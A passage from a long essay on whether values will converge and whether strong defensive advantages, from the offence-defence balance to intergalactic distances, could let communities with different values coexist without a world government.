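But people also agree on things such as health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Hedonists think only pleasant experience is good for people, while others think a life goes well when people get what they want. Both groups want to cure diseases today. If technology allowed them to design new minds, hedonists might create beings in uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the other group could find nearly worthless. Settling the facts would then expose a disagreement that had made little practical difference before. Forethought compares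 moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start together and each go ten metres in any direction will still be close, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart.

Some present agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. This shows that values can converge without anyone discovering new facts, but also suggests that they might diverge again if the pressure ended.

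Moral questions may also have true answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks, a view philosophers call moral realism. People might eventually discover these answers, as they have discovered much of physics. The spread of democracy and the abolition of slavery can look like early progress. Forethought replies that people who grew up with modern values will naturally see history as progress toward them. If different countries had industrialized first or won the major wars, the world might have converged on other values.

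Even a real discovery about ethics might not change what people do. Some philosophers think that anyone who judges an act to be wrong will feel some motivation to avoid it. If so, people who like their lives as they are may prefer not to learn which acts are wrong. Other philosophers think one can know that an act is wrong and not care at all. In either case, the world's most powerful people could keep pursuing incompatible goals even if scientists settled ethics as firmly as chemistry.

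People's values could also converge without any moral facts, if they corrected their mistakes, removed the contradictions in their views and thought for long enough. Assadi notes that there may be no single correct way to do this, and that people with different starting points might reach different conclusions even by the same method. Forethought finds agreement unlikely even between two people who both want as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on which of a vast number of possible experiences was best and what kind of brain or computer could produce it most efficiently. Without moral facts, nothing outside their own preferences would settle which experience was best, and what humans have in common is probably too vague to lead both of them to the same answer.

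Forethought asks whether people will agree closely enough to achieve a nearly ideal future, and it believes very few possible futures are nearly ideal. Preventing an evolutionary future requires less agreement, because people need to agree only on which competitive practices to stop, and they can do that for different reasons. The hedonist and his opponent would both object to a race that filled the world with minds that had neither experiences nor desires. Better knowledge of where competition was heading could therefore help even if people's deepest values never converged.

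### Moral trade

Forethought considers compromise more promising than full agreement. In a moral trade, people exchange favours to make the world better by their own standards. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

The gains could be much larger in space. Suppose most people want a comfortable society of a familiar kind, while a minority wants the greatest possible total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted, even though the minority began with little power.

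Groups that want to use the same places can sometimes combine their aims. Suppose one group values bliss, another values wisdom, and each controls 100 planets. If a shared way of life would achieve 80 per cent of what each group wants, adopting it on all 200 planets would give each the equivalent of 160 planets instead of 100. This only helps if the shared way of life achieves more than half of what each group wants. Two religions that demand exclusive worship of different gods may have no aims they can combine, even though their members could look very similar to an outsider. Forethought expects the same difficulty between groups that value resources linearly and have exact ideas about how to use them.

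Threats could also ruin these bargains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her what she wants. He loses resources if he gives in, and animals suffer if he refuses and she carries out the threat. On views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Moral trade also requires institutions that protect minorities, since a majority that could ban what a minority wants would have no need to bargain.

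Despite these problems, the essay's arguments made MacAskill more optimistic. He used to put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

### Whether reflection would come in time

Forethought lists an evolutionary future among the things that could stop moral agreement from doing any good. Even if nearly everyone held the same moral view, they might still fail to act on it together. People might also never reach agreement, because competition could change who takes part in the discussion.

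Digital minds that copied themselves fastest could outvote everyone else before a debate about ethics had finished. If they started as one mind in a million and doubled in number every month while the rest stayed constant, they would be half the population in about 20 months. Even without digital minds, people who care about the distant future might slowly gain influence by saving more than others do. Forethought cautions that such patient people could be selfish or badly mistaken, and that someone might make the most important decisions before their savings had grown enough to matter.

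AI could speed up reflection too. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulations of how their views would develop over millions of years of thought. But people might not accept the results, and Forethought compares explaining the results to them with explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. People may also choose AI advisers that never question their basic beliefs, as politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook.

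Competition might eventually make values more alike, for example if copies of a single very productive mind came to do most of the world's work. But the shared values would then be those of the most successful competitors. People would have to slow the competition before reflection could unite them around anything they care about now, and they would have to agree on how to slow it while their values still differed.

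## How a strong defensive advantage would remove the need to agree

If groups with clashing values could protect what they have easily enough, they would not have to agree on how to slow the competition between them. A strong defensive advantage is Assadi's third condition, and unlike a world government or a treaty, it restrains nobody. One country could fill itself with digital minds that do nothing but work, while people in a neighbouring country still spent half the day on music. The neighbouring country would become relatively poorer but keep its land and customs, because the richer country would lose more than it gained by taking them. In the pasture example, this would be like each herder having his own field, with a fence so strong that no village council had to guard it.

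### The Andaman Islands

Assadi suggests the foragers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, as a historical case. Farmers displaced foragers on the continents, but according to Assadi, farmers could not reach the most isolated islands before the early modern period. The sea therefore gave the islanders a strong defensive advantage without any effort on their part.

Distance was probably only part of their protection. The islands lie near the old sea route between India and China, and a ninth-century Arab account already describes them. Outsiders could have invaded long before they did, but sailors feared the inhabitants, and the islands had too little of value to justify an invasion.

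Better ships and a new motive changed this. After the Indian uprising of 1857, Britain wanted a remote prison, and in 1858 it founded a penal colony on the islands. The newcomers brought measles and other diseases. The Great Andamanese, who lived closest to the colony, fell from several thousand people to about 600 by 1901. A way of life that had been safe for thousands of years collapsed within a lifetime because of changes elsewhere.

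The people of North Sentinel Island still live by foraging and attack most visitors. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi mentions islanders throwing spears at helicopters. But spears would not stop the Indian navy, so the islanders now depend on the restraint of the Indian government, which forbids outsiders to approach the island.

### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two ways of thinking about it. The first is to ask whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack it, and the second is to ask whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to wait. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann,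 1998) uses only the first. It divides the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defending forces, the balance is 3 to 1.

Between equals, even a small advantage for the defender may be enough, but a small community facing everybody else needs a much larger one. Suppose a community has a share w of the world's resources and spends a fraction d of them on defence, while the rest of the world unites against it and spends a fraction a on the attack. The community holds out if the balance is at least

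k = a(1 − w) / (dw)

If a community has 5 per cent of the world's resources, its enemies have the rest, and each side spends a fifth of what it has, the community spends 1 per cent of the world total and its enemies spend 19 per cent. The community therefore holds out only if attack takes at least 19 times as many resources as defence. If it spends half of its resources while its enemies still spend a fifth, the required ratio falls to 7.6.

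The world might not unite. Against one power with 15 per cent of the world's resources, the community would need a defensive advantage of only 3 to 1 if each spent a fifth of its resources. A traditional military rule is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack to break through. An attacker who can choose that point may not need three times as many troops overall.

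### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

A fixed ratio implies that if $3 million spent on attack just overcomes $1 million spent on defence, $6 million will just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this is often wrong. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete wall, because the attacker can go around it. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have had a better chance.

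In their model of an invasion, a border has ten places where an attacker might strike, and only one unit of troops from each side can usefully fight at each. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength to break through at any of them. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own in as few places as it can.

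If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one place, where the defender has a tenth of a unit. The attacker loses 0.2 of a unit, and 0.8 gets through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With four each, only 0.8 gets through, and with five each, nothing does, because the defender now has half a unit at every place. So as both sides spend more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later.

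Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in the search for unknown flaws in software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender search for them independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has not found and repaired. If each finds five at random, the attacker has 2.5 usable flaws on average. If each finds all ten, the attacker has none. Automated tools could eventually give defenders this kind of security, but only if the tools found flaws faster than programmers introduced them. Until then, the tools might help attackers more.

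Missiles seem to be an exception. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a missile, and an attacker fires ten missiles at a defender who fires ten interceptors, two missiles get through on average. If each side fires 100, 20 get through. Enough interceptors to fill the sky would stop them all, but they would start getting in each other's way long before that. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think drones might fill the airspace around a target more successfully, since drones can hover and coordinate their movements.

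These results matter to a small community because some kinds of defence may depend on how much the community spends in absolute terms. In the border model, a defender with five units is safe from an attacker of any size, since only one attacking unit can fight at each place. A community that became rich enough to cover its whole border would be secure even with a tiny share of the world's wealth. However, the model includes only one round of fighting. Over more rounds, an attacker 19 times as large could send in fresh troops until the line broke.

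### Whether anyone can measure it

Critics object that scholars have no agreed definition of the offense-defense balance and no way to measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann wrote their article to answer both objections. The dispute has continued, and Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether technological, geographical and human factors form a meaningful balance that substantially affects war.

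Garfinkel and Dafoe define each offense-defense balance relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. A country may be nearly impossible to occupy but very easy to bombard, so a single number for its security would be misleading. The outcome of an attack is also uncertain and often partial, and a simple cost ratio can't represent this because it only shows whether the attacker has enough to win.

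Governments have seriously misjudged the balance between offence and defence. Before the First World War, European powers failed to foresee how much machine guns and barbed wire would help defenders, and they expected a much shorter war. Townsend (2020) points out in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* that what matters before a war is what leaders believe about the balance. Even a community with excellent defences could suffer a terrible attack if its enemies underestimated them. If the community overestimated its defences, it might drop out of the competition too early and discover its mistake only when it was invaded.

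### Protection by retaliation

A country can also protect itself by threatening to hurt an attacker so badly that victory would be worthless. Assadi imagines a world in which every state has an antimatter bomb that could destroy the planet. A state full of highly competitive digital minds would then have to leave its neighbours alone, because any of them could detonate their bomb. North Korea's nuclear weapons already deter attack in a similar way on a smaller scale.

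Finnveden remarked that it is strange to call such a bomb defensive. Assadi answers that the bomb can still meet his condition if it lets its owner protect resources without greatly limiting how the owner uses them.

A threat of retaliation need not be very believable to deter conquest. If an attacker would gain 1 unit from conquering a country and lose 100 from retaliation, the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below about 1 per cent. But a country is unlikely to start a world-destroying war over a single border village, so an attacker could take one village and return for another the next year. A minefield would protect the village as well as it protects a capital. Retaliation also requires the victim to know who attacked it, which may be impossible if a disease was released secretly.

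The worst weakness of this kind of deterrence is that a single failure would kill everyone, whereas the failure of a wall may end one community's independence. Suppose 200 states have these bombs, and each has a one in 100,000 chance every year of setting one off through an accident or a misjudged crisis. The world would have only about an even chance of surviving for 350 years.

### What a secure border leaves open

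A community that nobody can conquer may still depend on others for things it needs. Switzerland prepared to defend its mountains in the Second World War, and Germany never invaded. But the Swiss needed German coal, and they sold Germany arms and gave it credit to pay for them. A community could avoid such pressure by producing everything itself, though this would make it poorer. If the best medicines came only from abroad, its members might decide that independence was not worth going without them.

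They might also leave. Around three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. A traditional community next to a much richer country could lose its young people in the same way, and its customs would disappear without an invasion. It could stop them from leaving, but then it would be protecting its way of life from its own members. Immigration could also change the community if newcomers with different values became the majority.

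Persuasion is harder to judge. If people hear about a different way of life and decide they prefer it, they have arguably chosen their future. But competition would also favor messages that spread well, even if they were false or bad for the people who believed them. A community that wanted to keep such messages out would need censorship, which could damage its way of life more than the messages would.

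Foreign powers could also use threats. A navy that could not land troops might still blockade a port, and an air force might bomb a city until its government changed a law. Air pollution and infectious disease also cross borders, even if nobody intends harm. Assadi's podcast host suggested that people who care only about their own neighbourhoods have little reason to fight if those neighbourhoods are far apart. Assadi agreed that this describes his relationship with most people in the world, but noted that everyone shares the Earth's environment and that people's aims conflict more when they care about how everything goes.

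For people with such broad concerns, strong defences could even make things worse, because they would protect a brutal dictatorship as well as a peaceful community. If one country created millions of digital minds that suffered, its neighbours would have no way to rescue them.

Assadi also accepts that competition within each protected territory is a separate problem. Firms in the music-loving country could still replace their workers with more productive copies unless its government stopped them. Each community would need an authority that could restrain competition locally, as a world government would globally. This is a more familiar task, and a failure in one place would not necessarily spread to the others. But a community that became more aggressive through internal competition would test everyone else's defences.

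### How strong, broad and lasting the advantage must be

In the earlier example, the community survives at a balance of 7.6 to 1 by spending half of its resources on defence. It would hardly be free to live as it liked, since the need to compete would still determine how it used half of its economy. Many countries today spend close to 2 per cent on their armed forces. To survive at that level of spending, the community would need a balance of 190 to 1 against a united world that spent a fifth. Defence therefore has to be cheap enough for a community to pay for it and still keep a way of life that puts it at a disadvantage.

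A weaker defensive advantage could be worse than none. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. They do worse when offence has a large advantage, because war is likely, though wars tend to be short and do relatively little damage. They do worst in between, where deterrence takes a large army and any war is also large. The model has only two states, so it doesn't cover a small community facing a coalition, but it suggests that moving the balance gradually toward defence will not always make states better off.

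The advantage would also have to cover every kind of force an enemy could use, since an enemy blocked from using one kind could switch to another. A border that stops tanks is little help against a disease, or against a cyberattack that shuts down the water supply. To withstand dangers that do not involve force, a community would need to feed and supply itself and keep enough of its members willing to stay.

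A community that gives up competitive practices will probably grow more slowly than the others, so the defensive advantage it needs will increase over time. Suppose it begins with 5 per cent of the world's resources and grows by 1 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. If both sides spend a fifth of their resources on attack or defence, the advantage it needs will rise from 19 to 1 to about 135 to 1 after a century. Defences have to improve at least that fast, unless they become complete once a community is rich enough to cover every point of attack. The advantage also can't lapse for even a few years, because an enemy that is ready could seize the community's territory, and the community may never get it back.

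### Building defence on purpose

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed that governments and inventors deliberately speed up the development of technologies that favour defence. He made the case in *My techno-optimism*, an essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He calls the programme "d/acc", for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

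In *d/acc*, an update written a year later, Buterin (2025) restates the two tests for a technology. It should help people defend themselves more than it helps them cause harm, and it should spread power instead of giving it to a small elite. His models are Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia where many people long lived outside the control of the surrounding states. He contrasts them with medieval castles, which protected lords who ruled over everyone else.

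The update lists developments that Buterin sees as signs of progress, including open-source vaccines, growing interest in clean indoor air, and the use of zero-knowledge proofs in government identity systems. After Buterin's essay, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for companies working on defensive technology, according to 80,000 Hours.

This approach needs less agreement than a treaty does. A country that cleans the air in its schools will have fewer infections whether or not its neighbours do the same, so it has a reason to act alone. It has less reason to fund open-source vaccines, because it can use them without helping to pay for their development, but a single government or charity can still fund the work without waiting for others.

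The main objection is that many technologies serve both sides. A tool that finds flaws in software helps thieves as well as owners. A vaccine protects people from a disease, but an attacker that had vaccinated its own population could release that disease more safely. As Townsend explains, Jervis saw that even when defence has the advantage, states that cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones may face a security dilemma, in which each frightens the others by making itself safer. Jervis considered the situation "doubly stable" only when defence had the advantage and states could also tell the two kinds of weapon apart.

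Sharing a technology widely helps in some of these cases. If everyone has the vaccine, an attacker gains no advantage from having it. Technologies that work only where people install them, such as air filters, are also hard to turn against anyone. But sharing a tool for finding software flaws also gives it to thieves, and whether this helps defenders depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws. Someone has to judge each technology separately, often before its uses are clear. Companies will also still build offensive technologies if they can sell them.

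Buterin does not rely on defensive technology alone. According to Coinlive, the 2025 update also proposes making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and creating a global "soft pause" mechanism for industrial computer hardware. The pause would work only if the governments that control the supply of that hardware agreed to enforce it.

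## Whether distance in space favours the defender

The sea protected the Andaman Islanders until ships improved. If people or their machines ever settle other galaxies, the far greater distances might protect each settlement better than any border on Earth. In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge examined this idea by imagining a war between two civilizations that each control a galaxy. Rob Wiblin presents the analysis for 80,000 Hours in *War in space* (2026).

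The two galaxies are the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light years apart. That is close for galaxies, so the example favours the attacker. Both sides have about the same resources and have reached the limits of known physics and engineering, but neither can travel faster than light. Millidge considers three kinds of weapon and concludes that a well-prepared defender could withstand all of them.

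### Beams that cannot be aimed

A civilization that surrounded its stars with solar collectors could turn some of their power into laser beams. Nothing travels faster than light, so the victim would have no warning. Wiblin supposes that the attacker delivers 10³⁵ watts. At that power, the beam would take about a millisecond to deliver the roughly 10³² joules needed to pull the Earth apart against its own gravity. Wiblin says it would take a few microseconds, which would be right for a beam with the whole output of the galaxy. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that output at 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

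Millidge also assumes that mirrors a few thousand kilometres across could focus the beam on a target a few hundred kilometres wide. An anonymous physics critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that light spreads out too much for this. If the light has wavelength λ and the mirror has diameter D, the radius of the spot at distance L is

r = 1.22 λL / D

A beam of one-micrometre infrared light from a mirror 1,000 kilometres across would spread to a spot about 29 million kilometres in radius at Andromeda's distance. Shrinking the spot to Millidge's size would take a mirror wider than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The critique's figure is hundreds of times wider than that, which looks like an overestimate. Even spread across the whole 29-million-kilometre spot, 10³⁵ watts would still be about 28 billion times as strong as sunlight on Earth. The beam would kill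 everything on the side of a planet facing it almost at once, and in about six hours it would deliver enough energy to pull the planet apart.

The attacker's main difficulty is knowing where to aim. It sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the target has five million years to move. Stars and planets move predictably and would be easy to hit. But an artificial habitat could change its speed by 100 metres a second in a random direction and, ignoring the pull of other objects, be anywhere within 1.7 light years of its expected position when the beam arrived. A beam wide enough to cover that area would be only a tenth as strong as sunlight on Earth. The attacker would also have to target each of perhaps billions of habitats separately.

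### Projectiles and invasion fleets

A solid projectile travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light needs no explosive, because the collision alone would destroy almost anything. It could carry sensors to survey the defender's galaxy as it approached, and steer toward a particular habitat until the moment of impact.

However, the defender might see the projectile coming. Light from the launch takes 2.5 million years to arrive, while a projectile at 90 per cent of the speed of light takes about 2.78 million, which leaves about 280,000 years of warning. Wiblin says up to 250,000. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning falls to about 25,000 years, and the launch takes less than five times as much energy as at 90 per cent. These figures assume that the defender notices the launch. If it first sees the projectile ten light years away, it has just over a year at the lower speed and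 about five weeks at the higher one.

A small push is enough to make the projectile miss, so the defender doesn't have to destroy it. Changing the slower projectile's sideways speed by one metre per second when it is one light year from the target moves it about 35,000 kilometres off course, more than five times the radius of the Earth. The projectile can steer back, but it carries limited fuel, whereas the defender can power its lasers with a star.

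*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* questions whether such a push would take little energy. It estimates that deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile during its last hour or so would take about 10²⁰ joules. But at 90 per cent of the speed of light the projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, all of which the attacker had to supply, so even on this estimate the attacker uses about a million times as much energy as the defender.

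An invasion fleet is worse for the attacker, because it has to stop when it arrives. If its rockets expel exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, it needs about 240 tonnes of fuel per tonne of ship to stop from half the speed of light, and about 2.5 million tonnes to stop from 90 per cent. While braking, it also has to point its exhaust toward the defender, possibly for thousands of years. It could save fuel by braking with a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas between galaxies, but the drag would give off radiation the defender could see. The survivors would then face a civilization with all its industry around it, while their own supplies were millions of years away. Millidge thinks invasion makes sense only after a long bombardment has broken the defences.

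He says attacking a well-prepared galaxy would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". He advises defenders to avoid depending on anything that stays in a predictable orbit, and to take the hydrogen out of their stars and use it to power habitats that wander at random. He also advises them to build more sensors and lasers than they need and to hide enough weapons to strike back.

Wiblin concludes that conquering a prepared galaxy would use more resources than the attacker would gain. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would make more of them by not attacking. An attacker that hated its neighbour might accept the loss, but otherwise each galaxy would probably remain with whoever settled it first.

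### Ways the defence might fail

Millidge assumes that rivals are equally strong, which according to the critique makes the argument circular. A civilization that started a billion years earlier might control a thousand galaxies when it met a rival that had only one. If both used the same share of their resources, the smaller one would need a defensive advantage of more than 1,000 to 1. The million-to-one figure for deflection would be enough, but it applies only to projectiles that the defender has found and hit. If the attacker sent ten billion projectiles and the defence stopped all but one in a million, 10,000 would still get through. However, a civilization spread across a thousand galaxies would need millions of years to agree on an attack.

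The attacker could also use concealment, by keeping its projectiles cold and dark and having them give off heat only in directions where the defender had no sensors. The defender could reveal them by spreading thin clouds of dust along the likely routes, because anything moving that fast would flash when it hit the dust. The defender's habitats would be hard to hide, because any machine that uses energy gives off heat. That heat would be of little use for aiming a laser from another galaxy, because it would show where the habitats were in the distant past. But a projectile already inside the galaxy could follow the heat to its source, so scattering habitats works better against beams than against projectiles.

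Self-replicating probes are a more serious worry. An attacker could send tiny probes that land on neglected asteroids and build copies of themselves. If one got through and the number doubled every ten years, there would be a trillion after 400 years. They could then attack from a few light years away, without the delays that make intergalactic weapons inaccurate. Wiblin thinks a galaxy-wide monitoring system could find the probes, but it would have to work almost perfectly during a bombardment.

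Such a system would also have to inspect every asteroid and dead planet in the galaxy, whoever owned it. Somebody would need the authority to do this and destroy whatever the inspectors found. The appeal of a strong defensive advantage was that communities could live apart without a common ruler, but Millidge's analysis treats each galaxy as one united defender. If a galaxy's settlements were rivals, they might refuse to share sensor data or even help the invader. His result therefore applies more to peace between galaxies than to the freedom of anyone inside them.

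Defenders also have to give up efficient structures. Collectors around a star are a good source of power but an easy target. A large mind works fastest when its parts are close together. Light crosses a computer 1,000 kilometres wide in about three milliseconds, but takes more than eight minutes to travel between habitats as far apart as the Earth and the Sun. A civilization that valued enormous, fast minds would have to break them up or leave them exposed. Assadi's condition requires that people can protect their resources without greatly limiting how they use them, and these defences might not meet it even if they could never be beaten.

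Some weapons might make distance useless as a defence. Physicists have considered whether empty space might not be in its most stable state. If it isn't, a violent enough event might start a change that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy all ordinary matter in its path. Nobody knows whether this is possible, or whether anyone could trigger it on purpose. If someone could, the weapon would resemble the antimatter bomb in Assadi's example, which protects its owner only by threatening everyone, including the owner. Making stars explode would pose the same kind of danger on a smaller scale.

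Our understanding of physics may also be incomplete. If an attacker could send one end of a wormhole to another galaxy, its reinforcements might arrive instantly, though the defender could use wormholes too. A civilization millions of years older than ours would presumably know things that we don't, so we may be no more able to judge our safety from the physics we know than the Andamanese were to judge theirs by studying canoes.

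### Why orbit is different

Military writers who study present-day space warfare often reach the opposite conclusion. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Brian Goodman (2024), a major in the US Space Force, argues that attackers are gaining an advantage in Earth orbit. He calculates that the 24 satellites that GPS needs would cost about $11.9 billion at the price of the newest model. Researchers jammed the GPS signal to a drone at close range with $420 of equipment, and jamming it from a useful distance would cost perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. In 2008, the United States spent $40–60 million to shoot down one of its own satellites, which had cost hundreds of millions. Goodman puts the ratio of attack costs to defence costs at 1 to 4.

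He also expects cheaper launches to help attackers. Sending a kilogram into low orbit on a heavy rocket cost $11,600 in 2004 and $1,500 in 2018, so states can put weapons into space more easily. Better tracking makes satellites harder to hide. Machines that repair satellites could also damage them. In 2021 a Chinese satellite towed a dead one out of the way, and American commanders saw this as a possible threat to American satellites.

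Goodman's ratio compares the cost of an attack with the price of the target. To measure the offence-defence balance in the usual sense, it should replace that price with what the owner spends on defending the target, and nobody was defending the satellite that the United States shot down. Goodman also uses "offense dominant" loosely, to mean that attacking is easier than usual, even if defending is still easier. His evidence shows that satellites are expensive and exposed, but not that extra spending on their defence would be wasted.

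Millidge accepts the usual view that long distances favour defenders. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that remoteness has the opposite effect in space, because it deprives defenders of nearby bases, and that they also have nowhere to hide or dig in. Kleitz therefore thinks the best defence is an immediate counterattack, although deterrence and arms control could still prevent war. The two disagree less than they appear to, because they have different defenders in mind. A satellite's owner lives on the ground and may be no closer to it than the attacker is. Distance helps Millidge's defenders because they live and build in the place they are defending, so only the attacker has to travel.

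### Planets as targets

A civilization confined to one solar system would also be in a weak position. In *Colder Wars*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that rival star systems would have strong reasons to strike first. He imagines attackers throwing asteroids, or even small moons, at inhabited planets. These could come from any direction, and a fast one would arrive soon after the news of its launch. Blowing it up at the last minute would not help, because the pieces would keep moving toward the planet.

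Gwern also thinks retaliation would be a poor deterrent. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb to the country that made it, but if an attacker used a comet from the victim's own system, the victim could not tell from the comet who had sent it. The attacker could also steal a comet from a third system so that the victim would blame the wrong people.

Attacks at near-light speed would take a great deal of energy. Halley's Comet has a mass of roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ kilograms. Accelerating it to even a tenth of the speed of light would take about four minutes of the Sun's total output, or, on Ord's figures, more than 200 million years of humanity's present power use. Only a civilization that already controlled much of a star's energy could launch such an attack. A slower comet would take far less energy but give the defender more time to deflect it.

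The opening summary of *Colder Wars* calls pre-emptive strikes "nigh-guaranteed", but the argument doesn't support that much confidence. Gwern admits that a planet could have powerful lasers, thick armour and oceans to absorb heat. An asteroid could carry its own lasers, and he finds it unclear which side would win, but he then assumes that the attacker would. His argument that attackers would be difficult to identify doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is probably the stronger part of his case.

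Millidge would agree that planets are easy targets, and he expects the defender's advantage to shrink at shorter distances. At ten light years, an attacker's information is only 20 years out of date when its beam arrives. A habitat that changed its speed by 100 metres a second would by then be less than half the Earth–Sun distance from where the attacker expected it. A beam carrying the output of a single star could cover every place the habitat might be with light more than 20 times as strong as sunlight on Earth. From Andromeda, the area to cover would be so much larger that even 250 million such beams would light it far more weakly.

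The Earth is therefore an extremely exposed target. Its orbit is predictable far into the future, and nearly all humans live on it. Wiblin takes some comfort from the Earth's survival so far, since an advanced civilization nearby could have detected life here hundreds of millions of years ago and destroyed it.

The more immediate danger may come from other people. Deudney, who wanted states to restrain one another in a federation without a ruler, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that space has already made nuclear war more likely by giving missiles a route between continents. He thinks colonies would create many more severe threats. According to Bleddyn Bowen's review of the book, Deudney complains that enthusiasts for space settlement ignore the potential for violence and totalitarianism. For example, a colony that could deflect an asteroid from the Earth could also direct one toward it.

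Deudney is mostly concerned with the Solar System, so his argument is compatible with Millidge's. Spreading out might be very dangerous at first and much safer once settlements are millions of light years apart. Anyone who argues that we should leave Earth soon because distant galaxies would be safe still has to explain how humanity would survive the stage in between.

### When galaxies lose contact

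According to the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of space is accelerating, and distances between separate groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Gravity holds the galaxies within each group together.

Once two groups of galaxies are more than about 17.3 billion light years apart, the space between them grows too quickly for light to cross it. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2022) gives the distance to the nearest large galaxy outside our group as about 6 million light years. That distance has to double about 11.5 times to reach the limit, which takes roughly 138 billion years. Ord estimates that our group will be isolated after around 150 billion years, about eleven times the present age of the universe. Busha and colleagues, in *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, estimate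 that this will happen when the universe is 175 billion years old. Slower attackers lose access earlier. Spacecraft travelling at 2 per cent of the speed of light could no longer leave the group after about 80 billion years.

After that, no beam, probe or chain reaction spreading at the speed of light can pass from one group to another. This is the strongest possible defensive advantage, because no amount of resources would let an attacker reach its target, and the defender would not need to keep watch. The isolation would last for most of the time that civilizations could exist, since the smallest stars burn for trillions of years. Ord notes that disasters could no longer spread between groups, which might allow each group much more liberty in how it is run.

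The approach to isolation could be dangerous, however, because one group could still attack another after its victim had lost the ability to retaliate. A laser beam fired shortly before contact ends would still arrive, but the victim's reply would never reach the attacker. Because distances double every 12 billion years, attackers would have this advantage for the last 12 billion years of contact. Treaties between groups have the same problem, because the groups can exchange only a limited number of messages. Olson calculates that the Milky Way could exchange at most about 2,770 successive messages with any settlement outside its group, and only about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away. Each side might expect the other to cheat at the end, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

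Very distant settlements would be out of Earth's reach from the start. If settlers spread outward at close to the speed of light, seven eighths of the space they eventually filled would be too far away for even one signal to get back to Earth. A government on Earth could never find out what happened there, let alone enforce its laws. Neighbouring settlements could still attack one another until the expansion of the universe separated them too.

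All this depends on the expansion continuing to accelerate. Ord warns that the standard model is not settled science, and if the acceleration stopped, some groups might stay within reach of each other much longer or even permanently.

Expansion would also not protect rivals inside the same group, because it would never separate them. Our group contains about 55 galaxies, including the Milky Way and Andromeda, so the two civilizations in Millidge's example would never lose contact. In *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, Nagamine and Loeb simulated the future of nearby galaxies and found that these two will merge. Enemies that were once 2.5 million light years apart might then be 100,000 light years apart or less, and the delay in aiming a laser would fall from five million years to 200,000 at most. They would have to coexist for trillions of years with much less distance to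 protect them.

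## Whether other values last until defence protects them

If each galaxy stays with whoever settles it first, as Millidge's analysis suggests, the race to settle determines which groups end up with secure territory. Groups that care only about spreading might take nearly everything. Competition might also eliminate the other groups, or change their values, before they have anything to defend. A strong defensive advantage that began only after settlement would then preserve the outcome of that competition.

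### What a race for the stars selects

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models such a race. Hanson wanted to know whether a wave of alien colonists could have passed by and left the Solar System untouched. In the model, space is almost empty apart from "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and later launches seeds of its own. Each colony chooses how long to grow first, how far and how fast to send its seeds, and how tough to make them against dust and cosmic rays. Faster or tougher seeds take more resources, so the colony can launch fewer.

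Suppose a colony has resources R, each seed costs C, and the colony must launch A seeds for one to survive the journey. On average, the number that survive is

G = R / (CA)

If G were 2 at the edge of the wave, a colony could launch a little earlier, or build faster seeds, and still have more than one surviving offspring. Its descendants would pull ahead and take the empty oases. Others could then outrun them in the same way, until nobody could go faster without dying out. At that point G is exactly 1, so a frontier colony might launch a million seeds and expect to lose all but one.

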